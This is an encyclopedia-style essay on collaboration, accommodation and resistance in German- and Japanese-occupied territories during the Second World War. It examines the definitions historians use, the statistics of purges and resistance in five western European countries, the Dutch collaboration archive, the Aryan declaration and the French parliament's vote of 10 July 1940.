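# Collaboration and accommodation by occupied populations

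## What collaboration and accommodation mean

An occupation is the rule of a territory by a foreign armed power that is not its accepted and lawful sovereign. Most people under occupation keep working, obey and wait, while smaller numbers staff the occupier's offices, inform or carry arms for it, or resist it. Collaboration, used as a description and not a moral judgment, means any action that helps the occupier, whatever the motive. Accommodation means adjusting to the occupier's presence in order to go on living and working, without sharing its aims. The two can overlap. A baker who sells bread to the garrison to feed his family is accommodating himself to the occupation, but he is also collaborating, because his bread feeds the army that maintains it.

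An occupier needs order behind his lines, food and manufactured goods, workers, information about his enemies and, if the war lasts, soldiers, and he cannot easily bring all this from home. At its height the German empire in Europe held about 260 million subject people, twice the population of the United States at the time, according to *Vichy-washies* (Grigg, 1982), a review of the Swiss journalist Werner Rings's book on occupied Europe. The sociologist Jan Gross reduced what the Germans sought from the occupied to labour, expertise and authority, as reported in *Kollaboration im Zweiten Weltkrieg und im Holocaust* (Rossolinski-Liebe, 2019). Local authority is useful to an occupier because an order to deliver the harvest meets less resistance when it comes from a mayor or a priest whom people already obey.

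Information is the hardest thing for an occupier to bring from abroad. Foreign soldiers cannot tell their enemies from the civilians they live among, which political scientists call the identification problem. A neighbour who can point out the right house can save them a lot of searching. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–68 made contact with the insurgents.

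The occupier also decides whether he wants help, and what kind, as the Slovene historian Mlakar stresses. In Poland the Germans kept local policemen and mayors but wanted no Polish government. According to the online history encyclopedia EHNE, where the Germans did deal with governments, they generally preferred established elites to local extremists, as long as the elites kept order. Officials who stayed in their posts had some legal justification. Deák, in *Collaboration*, reads Articles 42 and 43 of the Hague rules of 1907 as a duty to obey an occupier who controls the territory and follows the convention. Article 43 also binds the occupier, who must restore public order and respect local law as far as he can. Governments in exile usually encouraged their civil servants to keep working.

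### The German and Japanese occupations

Germany annexed Austria in 1938, took the Czech lands in March 1939 and conquered Poland that September. Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France fell between April and June 1940, Yugoslavia and Greece in April 1941, and much of the western Soviet Union from June 1941. Under the armistice of 22 June 1940, German troops held northern France and the Atlantic coast, while Marshal Philippe Pétain's government ruled the rest from Vichy and bargained for a place in Hitler's Europe. The Germans occupied the remainder of France in November 1942. They were far more brutal in the east than in the west from the start, but their demands for food and workers grew everywhere as the war turned against them. Germany surrendered in May 1945.

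Japan's army seized Manchuria in September 1931 and set up the state of Manchukuo there the next year. Full-scale war followed in July 1937. By the end of 1938 Japanese forces held Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Wuhan, along with the main railways and much of the coast, but their control of the countryside in between was often weak. In March 1940 they installed a Chinese government in Nanjing under Wang Jingwei, a senior Nationalist politician. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, people in Manchuria had lived under occupation for almost fourteen years, compared with four years for Parisians.

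### How the word became an accusation

Before 1940 "collaboration" in French and English meant working together, typically on a play or a piece of research. The political theorist Digeser (2021), in *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*, traces the earliest hostile uses of the word to the political left. In the 1910s and 1920s Italians called a socialist willing to work with the Liberals a *collaborazionista*, and militants elsewhere attacked "class collaboration" between workers and employers.

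Article III of the 1940 armistice used the word blandly, requiring French administrators to collaborate with the German military authorities in a correct manner. Within weeks, politicians at Vichy had made collaboration a political programme. In July the foreign minister, Paul Baudouin, wrote of a "lasting collaboration with Germany" that would create a new Europe. Pétain met Hitler at Montoire on 24 October 1940 and told the French by radio a few days later that he was entering on the path of collaboration. Rossolinski-Liebe dates the word's political use from Montoire, which is too late on Digeser's evidence. Pétain meant a partnership with France as something like an equal, but Hitler did not. Hitler's ambassador in Paris reported that Hitler stammered over the word *Kollaboration*.

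Charles de Gaulle, speaking from exile in London, said in December 1940 that France's "collaboration" in the war amounted to Germany's use of France for the war. A Free French newspaper remarked a little later that Vichy's relationship to Germany was now roughly that of Syria and Indochina to France. In October 1942, Franck (1942) asked what in the psychology of French bureaucrats had made the policy possible, and attributed much of it to the silent consent of the highest officials. The word had come to refer to a kind of person and a crime by June 1943, when an Algiers paper reported the execution of "notorious collaborators" in the streets of Poitiers.

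During the war, Poles spoke of traitors and helpers. The word "collaboration" entered Polish only in 1945, and at first it referred only to Vichy. After the liberation, each country's courts defined collaboration for themselves. Deák compares some of the results. Norwegian judges punished Red Cross nurses who had worked in German military hospitals, and the Polish underground had condemned musicians for playing in German orchestras, yet French courts acquitted senior policemen who had handed over thousands of Jews. Crowds in France shaved the heads of women accused of sleeping with Germans, while very few men have ever faced the equivalent charge.

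Because "collaboration" can imply condemnation, some historians have preferred "cooperation". Rossolinski-Liebe objects that "cooperation" suggests equal partners, whereas occupier and occupied are unequal. That seems right, provided readers can take "collaboration" as a description without assuming guilt.

### Attempts to sort the cases

In 1968 the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished *state collaboration* from *collaborationism*, a distinction historians still use. State collaboration is cooperation by a defeated country's government or administration, which it justifies as serving the country's interests. Hoffmann's example was Vichy. Collaborationism is cooperation out of agreement with the occupier's ideology or war aims, as with Marcel Déat, a former socialist who ran a party and a daily newspaper in German-occupied Paris. According to a summary on Military Wiki, Hoffmann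 further divided state collaboration into reluctant acceptance of necessity and exploitation of it, and collaborationism into servile and ideological forms.

Vichy does not fit neatly into a scheme that separates collaboration for reasons of state from collaboration out of conviction. Its ministers used the defeat to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime, and they made the Germans offers of their own, including one to round up foreign Jews. It is hard to tell how much of that offer came from reason of state and how much from conviction. Many of the Paris collaborationists also thought themselves patriots, and one of them, Déat, was a minister at Vichy by the spring of 1944.

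Hoffmann's categories have little room for ordinary people, who are the subject of much of Philippe Burrin's book on occupied France. Burrin, a Swiss historian, thought "collaboration" unsuitable for those whose whole concern was to get through the war. They had a confused picture of the occupier, could not see how things would end, disagreed about the national interest and had to find food. He kept "collaboration" for people who sought a political understanding with the Germans and called the rest accommodation, the path that most of the French took, in the summary of Publishers Weekly's *France Under the Germans* (1997). (The term came from the Dutch historians Ernst Kossmann and Hans Blom, according to *Collaboration with the Third Reich*, an essay in the Jewish Political Studies Review.)

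Burrin distinguishes accommodation from collaboration largely by what people wanted, so the French employees who kept the electricity and water running in Paris were accommodators if they merely wanted to do their jobs and eat. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin propose a test based on what people contributed, which Digeser applies to the same people. They define a collaborator as someone who takes his part in a wrongful plan that others have made and adjusts his actions to it. The Paris employees would probably count as collaborators under this test because they took German orders and made the occupation workable, but most of the women with shaven heads would not.

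Rings graded collaboration by how far the collaborator shared Nazi ideology. An *unconditional* collaborator, such as Vidkun Quisling, the leader of Norway's fascist party, shared it. A *conditional* one agreed with part of it, helped with part of the German programme and would change sides given a good moment. Rings thought this was the most common form, and Pétain fits it fairly well. A *neutral* collaborator worked with the enemy without sharing its beliefs, as did the Belgian civil servants who stayed in their posts. A *tactical* one cooperated for his own purposes, such as protecting the population. The usual example is the Danish government, which remained in office under the Germans until August 1943. The local Nazis won 2 percent of the vote in the free elections it held that March.

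A neutral civil servant and a tactical one can be hard to tell apart, because they may stamp the same forms in the same office and differ only in their intentions. Grigg found a book arranged under such headings "more confusing than enlightening".

*Attentisme* means waiting to see who wins before committing to either side. Atkin's *Interpreting Vichy Regime* describes most of the French as waiting on events, loyal to Pétain though not necessarily to his government. A French-language course text, *La France dans la Seconde Guerre mondiale*, uses the word for a national policy of watching the war "from the balcony", and names Pétain and the royalist writer Charles Maurras as its champions. Once compulsory labour service began in 1943, young men called up to work in Germany could no longer wait and had to go or hide.

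Pétain has now appeared as an example of state collaboration, conditional collaboration and *attentisme*. Deák points out that a narrow definition, under which a collaborator volunteers help to serve the enemy's cause, would exclude him because his aim was to save the French empire. Each label is reasonable, since Pétain had several aims at once and the labels describe different things about him.

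Lower-ranking officials could both help and harm the same population. Rossolinski-Liebe describes Polish village heads, mayors and policemen who were not antisemites and sometimes helped or even rescued Jews, but still assisted the Germans in hunting them. Suppose an official draws up arrest lists and secretly warns some of the people on them. If the lists are his cover for the warnings, Rings would call him tactical. If he simply wants to keep his post and warns only people he likes, he is a neutral collaborator. His motive makes no difference to the people he doesn't warn. Even the warnings prove little about him, because Palgrave's *The Banality of Judgment* notes that officials in some German satellite states protected Jews for a price. Membership of the resistance doesn't prove much either, since some resisters also helped to murder Jews.

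Deák's hardest case is the Jewish family that owned the Weiss Manfréd works near Budapest. The family made tanks, guns and aircraft for Germany throughout the war, but in his view that output also helped Hungary's regent refuse Hitler's 1943 demand to kill the country's Jews. When the Germans invaded in March 1944, the owners sold the works to the SS, which flew the family to Portugal.

Digeser doubts that a sharper definition would help much, because some of these cases stay borderline however much we learn about them. An occupier can exploit this by arguing that everybody has a duty to report crime, and that if reporting a crime is not collaboration, the next small step may not be either. Resisters can extend the term in the same gradual way, until they count anything short of resistance as treason.

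### Conduct and conviction

In August 1943 Adam Ciepliński, a watchman for the town administration of Pilzno in southern Poland, and two other people seized a Jewish man named Kupfeld. The mayor locked him up and sent for the Polish police, who took him to Dębica, where German police shot him. Rossolinski-Liebe writes that everyone involved in such arrests knew how they would end. Their motives are much less clear. Antisemitism, fear, the influence of the local group and the decay of morals during the war all played a role in cases like this one, and the arrest alone doesn't show which of them led to it.

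Kalyvas separates two meanings of "popular support": an attitude, which is a preference for one side, and behaviour, which is what a person does for that side. He writes about civil war, but many of his cases come from occupations, where attitudes and behaviour can differ just as much. His best illustration comes from a book by an American officer, Stuart Herrington, about the South Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa. A rice farmer there might play the outraged peasant at a midnight anti-government rally while a Communist organiser watched. The next morning he would send his children to the new government school and vote while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Vietcong reported that 90 percent of the villagers actively supported the revolution. The village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, almost unanimously for anti-Communists. Both reports may have been accurate about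 what people did, but each side mistook the behaviour it saw for an attitude.

Outside observers make the same mistake, with more freedom to choose the explanation they prefer. Because the same conduct is consistent with either grievance or coercion, those who favour the rebels can attribute help for the rebels to grievance and help for the government to coercion, while those who favour the government do the reverse.

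Historians can seldom recover private opinion, but Vichy's postal censors left an unusual sample of it. In December 1943 they opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime listed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic. Kalyvas uses the figures to challenge the assumption that the French quietly supported the resistance. They deserve some caution, because anyone who suspected that the censor was reading was unlikely to praise a bombing, and a person could dislike bombings without supporting Vichy.

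Even enlistment does not always show belief in the occupier's cause. One recruit to the French Waffen-SS in Marseille explained that he had gambled away his week's pay, that his mother had threatened to send him to his father unless he got it back, and that he had signed up because he could not find the money. The historian Paul Jankowski, who studied contemporary records of such men, estimated that as many as 80 percent had mixed motives.

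Kalyvas assumes that a small minority is committed and that the majority changes its behavior with its circumstances, above all with which side controls the village. Rather than look for a single motive behind collaboration, he studies acts that leave evidence: evading taxes, fleeing, passing information to the other side, and openly joining it.

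## How many people collaborated, resisted or waited

Historians have to count collaborators and resisters from lists made for other purposes. Parties tracked who had paid their dues, prosecutors looked for cases, and ministries decided who deserved a veteran's card. The totals depend heavily on which list a historian uses.

### Where the numbers come from

The membership rolls of collaborationist parties and military units give the narrowest count of collaborators. They leave out people who helped the occupier without joining anything, and they include people who joined to keep a job. Some totals give peak membership and others give everyone who ever joined, and the two can differ greatly. In the Lebanese civil war, the militias never had more than 30,000 fighters at once, but 90,000 to 100,000 people served in them over fifteen years, according to figures in *A Theory of Irregular War I*.

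Intelligence services kept lists of suspects during the war, and one French file names 95,314 collaborators. Agents had good reason to report a party official or a Gestapo interpreter, but much less reason to report a foreman who filled German orders. They could seldom check a tip before recording the name.

Post-war prosecutions produce much larger numbers, but these depend on each country's laws and on how willing its citizens were to accuse one another. In the Netherlands, some suspects were acquitted because neighbours had reported them out of revenge, according to *Stormloop op oorlogsdossiers BHIC Den Bosch*, a report on the Dutch files by the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant. Prosecutors also could not charge collaborators who had died, including those whom resisters had shot.

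Statistics on resisters mostly count people who held veterans' cards. In France, an applicant for the card of a "volunteer combatant of the Resistance" normally had to show at least ninety days' service before 6 June 1944, the day of the Normandy landings. This rule excluded many who joined in the summer of 1944, as well as people who helped without belonging to a unit, such as a farmer's wife who fed a group of men in the woods. Others qualified but didn't bother to apply, and some applicants received the card because a friend vouched for them as a favour.

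To study opinion rather than membership, historians use intercepted mail and the reports of policemen and prefects (the officials who ran the French departments for Vichy). A prefect learned what people thought from his policemen, local notables and talk overheard in queues. He also had a reason to understate hostility to the government, since his superiors might blame him for it. His reports are better evidence of how the mood changed from month to month than of the share of people who held any view.

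### Five countries compared

The table compares party membership, purges and resistance in five western countries. The Dutch purge figures come from sources discussed below. The others are rounded totals commonly given in histories of each country, and the Belgian purge figures go back to a 1991 study by Luc Huyse and Steven Dhondt. They are accurate enough to compare orders of magnitude.

| Country | Population, 1940 | Collaborationist party members | Investigated | Convicted | Resisters |
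|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 40 million | under 220,000 (all movements, 1940–44, with North Africa) | over 300,000 | about 95,000 | about 220,000 volunteer combatant cards |
| Belgium | 8.3 million | about 50,000 (the Flemish VNV alone, at its peak) | 405,000 | 53,000 | several overlapping official statuses, no single total |
| Netherlands | 8.9 million | about 100,000 (NSB, at its peak) | 425,000 | 50,000 to 66,000 | about 15,000 Resistance Memorial Crosses |
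| Norway | 3.0 million | about 43,000 (Nasjonal Samling, at its peak) | 93,000 | 46,000 | about 40,000 in the military resistance, May 1945 |
| Denmark | 3.8 million | about 20,000 (DNSAP, at its peak) | 40,000 arrested | 13,500 | about 50,000 in organised groups, May 1945 |

On these figures the Norwegian authorities punished about 1.5 percent of the country's population and the French about 0.24 percent. Differences in law and prosecution help explain this gap, so it doesn't show that Norwegians were six times as likely to collaborate. Norwegian law made membership of Quisling's party punishable in itself, so prosecutors could work through the party's card index, and many of those punished received only a fine or a loss of rights. In France, where a French government had ordered much of the collaboration, an official could plead that he had obeyed his lawful superiors. Danish courts tried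 informers and men who had served in German uniform, but never tried the ministers who had cooperated with Germany up to August 1943.

The figures for resisters are even harder to compare. The Dutch government created its memorial cross only around 1980, by which time many of those eligible had died. The Norwegian and Danish figures count members of organisations at liberation, after many new people had joined. Somebody who joined in April 1945 therefore counts as a resister in Denmark but would probably have joined too late to get a card in France.

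### The Dutch files

The Netherlands has the fullest records. Its Central Archive for Special Jurisdiction (CABR, from its Dutch initials) holds nearly four kilometres of files from the special legal system that investigated suspected collaborators after the war. Most accounts put the number of suspects at about 425,000. Press reports sometimes present these suspects as guilty. *Netherlands' Nazi collaboration files spark privacy debate* (Schulten, 2025), for example, introduces them as people who had collaborated.

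Even the size of the archive depends on what one counts. *Oorlog voor de Rechter (War in Court)*, a project page of the Dutch war-studies institute NIOD, refers to some 300,000 people. A bill summary from the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, gives about 485,000 files, and Netwerk Oorlogsbronnen's *TRIADO brengt het CABR digitaal tot leven* gives more than 670,000. Presumably many people had more than one file. Some of the people named in the card index were witnesses or victims rather than suspects, according to Open Archieven's *CABR files*.

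The numbers fall at each stage of the legal process. In the days and weeks after the liberation, the Dutch authorities arrested an estimated 150,000 to 180,000 people, according to NIOD's *Truth and deception in the archives*. Exhibition texts from the Oranjehotel, a wartime prison that is now a memorial, put the number held in camps and prisons at 120,000 to 150,000. They also note that the authorities held suspects without a court order and made membership of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, a crime after the fact. About 66,000 people appeared before the special tribunals and about 50,000 received prison terms, according to Omroep Brabant's *Was mijn opa fout in de oorlog?*. Nearly 1,900 received sentences of ten years or more. The courts passed 152 death sentences, and firing squads carried out 40.

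NIOD has published two percentages that probably describe the same cases. Its project page says 20 percent of suspects were convicted, while its essay on the archives says 13 percent of files reached a court or tribunal. Twenty percent of 300,000 people is 60,000, and 13 percent of 485,000 files is 63,000. Reuters' *Dutch online archive identifies suspected WW2 Nazi collaborators* says a fifth of the 425,000 suspects appeared before a court, which would be 85,000 people. That is well above the other counts, and may come from applying the percentage to the wrong total. The BBC's *Names of 425,000 suspected Nazi collaborators published* reports that more than 150,000 people faced some form of punishment. Most of those punished without a conviction were probably people whom prosecutors released on conditions, without a trial.

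NIOD's two accounts conflict over everyone else. The project page says most were found innocent, while the essay says nobody ever proved the guilt or innocence of more than half of the 425,000. The essay is more convincing. Prosecutors dropped most cases because they had too many, and dropping a case is not the same as an acquittal. Omroep Brabant adds that the number of acquittals is unknown because there is little research on them.

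The contents of a file can also mislead. *Was opa fout in de oorlog?* (Haverkamp, 2026) describes the historian Jan Julia Zurné's analysis of more than a thousand post-war interrogations, most of them conducted by experienced policemen. The written reports omit the questions, so a suspect seems to volunteer a list of his misdeeds in stiff official language when he may have been answering leading questions one by one. A report might record that he kept a radio despite the ban but leave out why he joined the NSB or whether he believed in National Socialism. Anyone who uses the archive to count convinced Nazis therefore has to make assumptions about what the suspects believed.

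More people can now check such things for themselves, though the files are not yet online. The legal restriction on the archive, known as the CABR, expired on 1 January 2025, and the list of names went online that month. The Dutch privacy regulator had warned against publishing the files themselves because some of the people in them are still alive, so the archivists postponed it. Since July 2025 readers have been able to consult the digitised files by appointment at the National Archives in The Hague. In 2025, 11,274 people reserved material from the CABR, more than five times as many as in 2024, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Ministerraad akkoord*. Eleven regional centres opened access in February 2026 to relatives, journalists and researchers with a stated question. In September 2026 the lower house was about to vote on a change in the law that would permit online publication, according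 to Hell's *Amendment to the Archives Act*.

### A narrow and a broad answer for the Netherlands

Expressing these counts as shares of the adult population requires an estimate of its size. The Dutch electoral roll listed about 5.3 million people in 1946, when the voting age was 23, so 5.5 million is a reasonable round figure for people over twenty.

| Who counts as a collaborator | Number | Share of adults |
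|---|---|---|
| People sentenced to prison | 50,000 | 0.9% |
| People brought before a tribunal | 66,000 | 1.2% |
| NSB members at the party's peak | 100,000 | 1.8% |
| People punished in some form | 150,000 | 2.7% |
| People investigated | 425,000 | 7.7% |
| Everybody whose work served the occupier, if that was one adult in four | 1.4 million | 25% |

If we strictly count only people whom a court sent to prison, about one adult in 110 was a collaborator. Counting every suspect raises the figure to one in 13. That is surely too high for what post-war law meant by collaboration, since it includes people whose neighbours had lied about them. But it is too low for collaboration in the broad sense, because prosecutors had no interest in most of the railwaymen, clerks and factory hands whose daily work the Germans needed.

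The figure in the last row depends heavily on an assumption. If half of all adults did work that served the occupier in some way, the share would be 50 percent. If a baker who sells bread to the garrison counts, then perhaps the farmer who sold him the flour does too, and almost everyone could be included. The Dutch evidence therefore supports an answer of about 1 percent or one of 25 percent or more, depending on the definition, and a share of collaborators means very little unless the definition is given.

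### Paxton's 2 percent

The best-known estimate of the size of the French resistance comes from the American historian Robert Paxton, who wrote in *Vichy France* (1972) that about 2 percent of French adults, or some 400,000 people, took part in organised resistance. He based this on official recognition after the war, adding about 100,000 dead to about 300,000 recognised veterans.

Two percent is a little too high for 400,000 people, because it implies that France had only 20 million adults. France had about 40 million people, of whom roughly seven in ten were over twenty, so 400,000 people were 1.4 percent of its 28 million adults. They were 1.6 percent of the 24.6 million people registered to vote in October 1945, the first national election in which French women could take part. The 220,000 holders of volunteer combatant cards alone were 0.8 percent of people over twenty.

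There are better reasons to think the estimate too low. It depends on recognition, which was incomplete, and it leaves out people who belonged to no organised group but without whom such groups could not have survived. The French historian François Marcot distinguishes the resistance as an organisation from the resistance as a wider movement, which includes those who sheltered a fugitive or looked away at the right moment. Paxton allowed for some of this. He thought that adding everyone willing to read an underground newspaper would bring the total to about two million, which he calculated as 10 percent of adults. If there were 28 million adults, it would be 7 percent.

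His estimate is reasonably accurate as a measure of organised resistance. Organised resisters were probably between 1 and 2 percent of French adults over the whole occupation, and fewer at any given moment before 1944. The figure does not measure the share of the French who wanted Germany to lose.

### The Montpellier letters

Vichy's censors opened mail around Montpellier in December 1943 and found 3,976 letters hostile to the resistance and 142 sympathetic to it, according to figures the British historian H. R. Kedward published in 1993. The counts look like direct evidence of what people wanted.

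The letters are a poor sample of opinion. They come from one region in one month, and only from people who chose to write about attacks, which those upset by the attacks would be more likely to do. One angry person could have written several. The censors also decided for themselves which letters were hostile.

Fear of the censor matters most. The censors found 28 hostile letters for every sympathetic one. They would have found the same ratio if opinion among letter-writers was evenly divided but hostile writers were 28 times as likely to put their view on paper. That is a large difference, but praising an attack could lead to arrest, while deploring one carried little risk. If hostile writers were ten times as likely to put their view on paper, the 142 sympathetic letters would represent 1,420 sympathisers who would have written had they felt free to, and sympathisers would make up 26 percent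 of those with a clear view.

Still, frightened supporters of the armed resisters could have left the attacks out of their letters, and thousands of people chose to complain about them. Some may have wanted to show a censor their loyalty, but it is hard to believe that most did. The letters are decent evidence that many people in the region disliked what armed resisters were doing, but almost no evidence of how many supported Vichy or hoped the Germans would win.

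### Whether the rest waited

About 2 percent of French adults committed themselves to one side, counting Paxton's 400,000 resisters and the at most 220,000 people who joined collaborationist movements. The figure for the Netherlands is 2.6 percent, based on a common estimate of 45,000 people in organised resistance and the 100,000 members of the NSB. Such small shares are also usual in civil wars. The political scientist Mark Lichbach has proposed a "five percent rule", under which about one person in twenty actively and militantly supports some side. A study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962, also cited in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, found that fighters and other strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7 percent.

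The rule has exceptions. In the parts of El Salvador that the political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied, about a third of the peasants who had stayed supported the insurgents. Some of the evidence that supporters were a tiny minority is also weak. Greek Communist rebels kidnapped the BBC correspondent Kenneth Matthews in 1948. After his release, he told British officials that no more than 1 percent of the people in rebel territory really favoured the rebels, but as a captive he was not well placed to know.

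It seems safe to say that most people joined neither side. Saying that they *waited* also attributes a state of mind to them, and this claim usually comes from subtracting the collaborators and resisters from 100 percent. The result depends on who counts as having taken sides, even when people's behaviour is the same. In the Netherlands it is 98.8 percent if only prisoners and holders of the memorial cross count, 91.5 percent if everybody investigated and everybody in organised resistance does, and about 74 percent if a quarter of adults are counted as having collaborated through their work.

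The remainder also includes people who did very different things. Around a million French soldiers spent the whole occupation as prisoners of war in Germany and had little chance to join anything in France. Jews in hiding were trying to stay alive, and the families who hid them took a risk that many card-holding resisters never took. Most people who sent anonymous denunciations are in the remainder too, because they never joined a collaborationist party. Some people belong in the counts of both collaborators and resisters. François Mitterrand, the future French president, worked for Vichy, accepted a decoration from it and then became a leader in the resistance.

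To show that people waited, one needs evidence that they watched the war and adjusted to it, and there is some. Matthews thought that most of the Greeks he saw would reluctantly accept rebel rule if they believed it was there to stay. He had better grounds for this than for his 1 percent figure, since he was reporting how people around him behaved. The historian Truman Anderson studied one area of German-occupied Ukraine and concluded that, apart from small numbers of activists, most people would obey whichever side looked more credible at the time. The late rush into the Danish and French resistance fits the same pattern, although it included young men who had not been waiting but had gone into the woods to escape labour service in Germany.

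People who were only waiting also affected the outcome. Armed groups ask only a few people for active help and mainly want the rest not to betray them. The American journalist Neil Sheehan noticed in the Mekong Delta that peasants who kept quiet about the Vietcong did the same damage to the Saigon government whether their silence came from fear or sympathy, because the government needed them to talk. A villager in occupied France who knew where the resisters slept, told nobody, and delivered his grain quota on time does not appear in statistics of either resistance or collaboration.

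## Governing through the existing state

In most of occupied western Europe, the official who collected a farmer's grain quota had held the same post before the war. He still answered to the same ministry, but a small German staff now oversaw it, an arrangement the Germans called a supervisory administration. The European Holocaust Research Infrastructure's *General Introduction Part II*, which compares the persecution of the Jews in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, says the Germans used this system in all three countries because they had neither the men nor the money to run them themselves.

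Governing through the existing state gave the occupier working tax offices, railways and police forces. Officials cooperated to keep public services going and hoped to soften German orders. When the Dutch and Belgian cabinets fled to London in May 1940, they told the top civil servant in each ministry, the secretary-general, to stay and cooperate. The secretaries-general also wanted to keep local fascist parties out of power, and their countries needed German trade because the war had cut off overseas markets.

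The Germans' early demands were usually small or looked like ordinary administration, but the later ones were more serious. Officials objected, perhaps won a delay or a milder wording, and then complied, reasoning that a German or a local Nazi would do the job more harshly if they resigned. This reasoning applied equally to small and terrible demands, so officials could not use it to decide when to resign. Their compliance also produced card files and camps, which the Germans could later use without asking anyone.

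In 1941 Werner Best, an SS lawyer in the military administration in Paris, compared Germany's supervisory administrations and favoured those that needed the fewest Germans. Police numbers show roughly how thinly the Germans could spread themselves. The table combines EHRI's 1942 police figures with the countries' 1940 populations.

| Country | German police | Inhabitants per German policeman | Jews in 1940 | Share who did not survive |
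|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7,400 | 5,400 | 320,000 | about 25% |
| Belgium | 1,800 | 4,600 | 66,000 | about 40% |
| Netherlands | 4,700 | 1,900 | 140,000 | up to 75% |

Across the Netherlands, Belgium and France, more Jews died where German police were more concentrated, but three countries are too few to prove much, and they differed in other ways. For example, an SS-dominated civilian administration ran the Netherlands, while generals ran Belgium and occupied France.

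### The Dutch declaration

In October 1940 every Dutch public servant received a form, which the Dutch called the "Aryan declaration", asking about their own religion and their family's. One version was for people without Jewish parents, grandparents or spouses, and another was for everyone else. Almost all of some 200,000 public servants filled it in, including the judges of the Supreme Court, and at most a few dozen refused.

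Each form that a non-Jewish teacher signed narrowed the search for Jews, though it seemed harmless to him because it asked only for a fact about himself. In November 1940 the Germans ordered the removal of Jewish officials. The secretaries-general had protested that the Dutch constitution and the Hague rules forbade discrimination by race or religion, and they got the Germans to call the removals suspensions. Early in 1941 the suspensions became dismissals. Some professors and churches objected openly, and students went on strike. The Germans responded by closing the universities of Leiden and Delft.

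For the next steps, the Germans needed less and less consent from senior Dutch officials. In January 1941 they ordered all Jews to register, and municipal clerks recorded their details. In March 1942 Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police in the Netherlands, told Karel Frederiks, the secretary-general for the interior, that the Jews were no longer his business. Frederiks protested in private and stayed in his post. That spring lower officials helped to send unemployed Jewish men to labour camps inside the country. In October Rauter had the camps emptied and the men's families rounded up, more than 12,000 people altogether. According to EHRI, this operation accounted for 12 percent of all Jews deported from the Netherlands.

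If officials had refused en masse in October 1940, the Germans would have had a large gap in their information and could not easily have replaced the civil service. But each official had to decide without knowing what the others would do, and one who refused alone would have lost his job.

### The vote of 10 July 1940

French members of parliament faced a similar difficulty when they met in the casino at Vichy on 10 July 1940, less than three weeks after the armistice, to vote on giving Pétain full powers, including the power to write a new constitution. The result was 570 to 80, with 20 abstentions, according to *10 July 1940*, a page on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire. The Communists were absent because they had lost their seats after the Nazi–Soviet pact, and a group of members who wanted to continue the war had sailed to North Africa. The absences don't explain the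 result, because almost 70 percent of all French legislators voted yes, as calculated by PLEA, a Canadian legal-education organisation.

The Socialist leader Léon Blum, who voted no, later blamed his colleagues' fear of fascist gangs in the streets of Vichy, of French troops at Clermont-Ferrand and of the Germans fifty kilometres away at Moulins. Others called the vote a "day of dupes", saying members did not understand what they were giving away.

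The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff thinks neither explanation is enough. His book *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008) compares the French vote with the Reichstag's March 1933 vote to let Hitler legislate without it. His essay *Abdication and political collapse*, published by Politika, examines the German case. All 94 Social Democrats present voted against the bill, although they had more to fear from Nazi violence than the Catholic Centre Party, which voted for it. The Centre's leaders had been warning of a Nazi dictatorship for weeks, so they did not act out of ignorance. Nor did they simply agree with Hitler. One former chancellor called the bill the most monstrous thing ever asked of a parliament, and a colleague described the decision as one of the hardest of his life.

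Ermakoff's own explanation starts from this indecision. A few people in such a group will resist whatever the others do, and a few will defect. Most don't want to stand alone, so they look for a sign of where the group is going. Sometimes a few members commit themselves publicly, and others follow their example a few at a time. At other times nobody moves first, and people work out what the rest will do from private conversations or an event everyone has seen. The Centre's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, told his colleagues that no one could take responsibility for an isolated vote and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". Ermakoff adds that people find reasons for a choice after making it, which would explain many of the later claims to have been deceived.

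Members at Vichy saw little open opposition around them. On 9 July Édouard Herriot, the president of the Chamber, had urged them not to disturb the unity around the Marshal. The next day the bill's supporters cut the debate short before its opponents could make their case. In a VoxEU column on the vote, the economists Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck also stress peer pressure, and conclude that democracies need members who don't just follow their peers. *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties*, by the same three economists, found that members from political families founded by a defender of democracy gave democracy more support in the vote. These members may have been influenced by their families as well as by their colleagues.

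The French historian Wieviorka, in *Orphans of the Republic*, argues that most of those who voted yes had considered the matter, and that political culture and regional origin influenced votes on both sides. He and Ermakoff can both be right, because legislators weighing their votes could sensibly consider what their colleagues would do. Paxton's view, which PLEA quotes, that the end of the republic "reflected almost unanimous French public opinion" is a harder problem for Ermakoff. If the public wanted Pétain, their representatives may have been following them rather than one another. These influences are difficult to separate, since a deputy looking for guidance in July 1940 would have found much the same opinion among his colleagues in the casino as in his constituency.

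### Pétain's regiments

Pétain owed much of his prestige to his command at Verdun in 1916, which the French remembered as their greatest feat of endurance in the First World War. In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much this prestige affected collaboration. They relied on the way the army assigned regiments to the battle. Most line infantry regiments recruited from a particular district, and Pétain sent each one into the line for a few days before resting it. He commanded there from 26 February to 1 May, and 92 of the 152 line regiments that fought at Verdun served under him. Joseph Joffre, the commander-in-chief, chose the regiments according to the needs of the whole front, so whether a town's men served under Pétain or his successors had almost nothing to do with the town itself.

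If so, the two groups of towns should have been alike before the war, and the available evidence suggests they were. Within the same department, towns whose regiments served under Pétain at Verdun had populations similar to the others. They had also voted like the others in 1914, with similar turnout, and lost about the same share of their people in the First World War.

Cagé and colleagues then looked for these towns in a file of 95,314 names compiled in 1944–45 by Colonel Paul Paillole, the head of French military intelligence. The file includes 17,968 members of Déat's party, 15,404 members of the Milice (Vichy's paramilitary force) and 5,274 people who worked for the Gestapo. Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun produced about 7 percent more collaborators per head than comparable towns in the same department (roughly 3 to 11 percent, based on the standard error).

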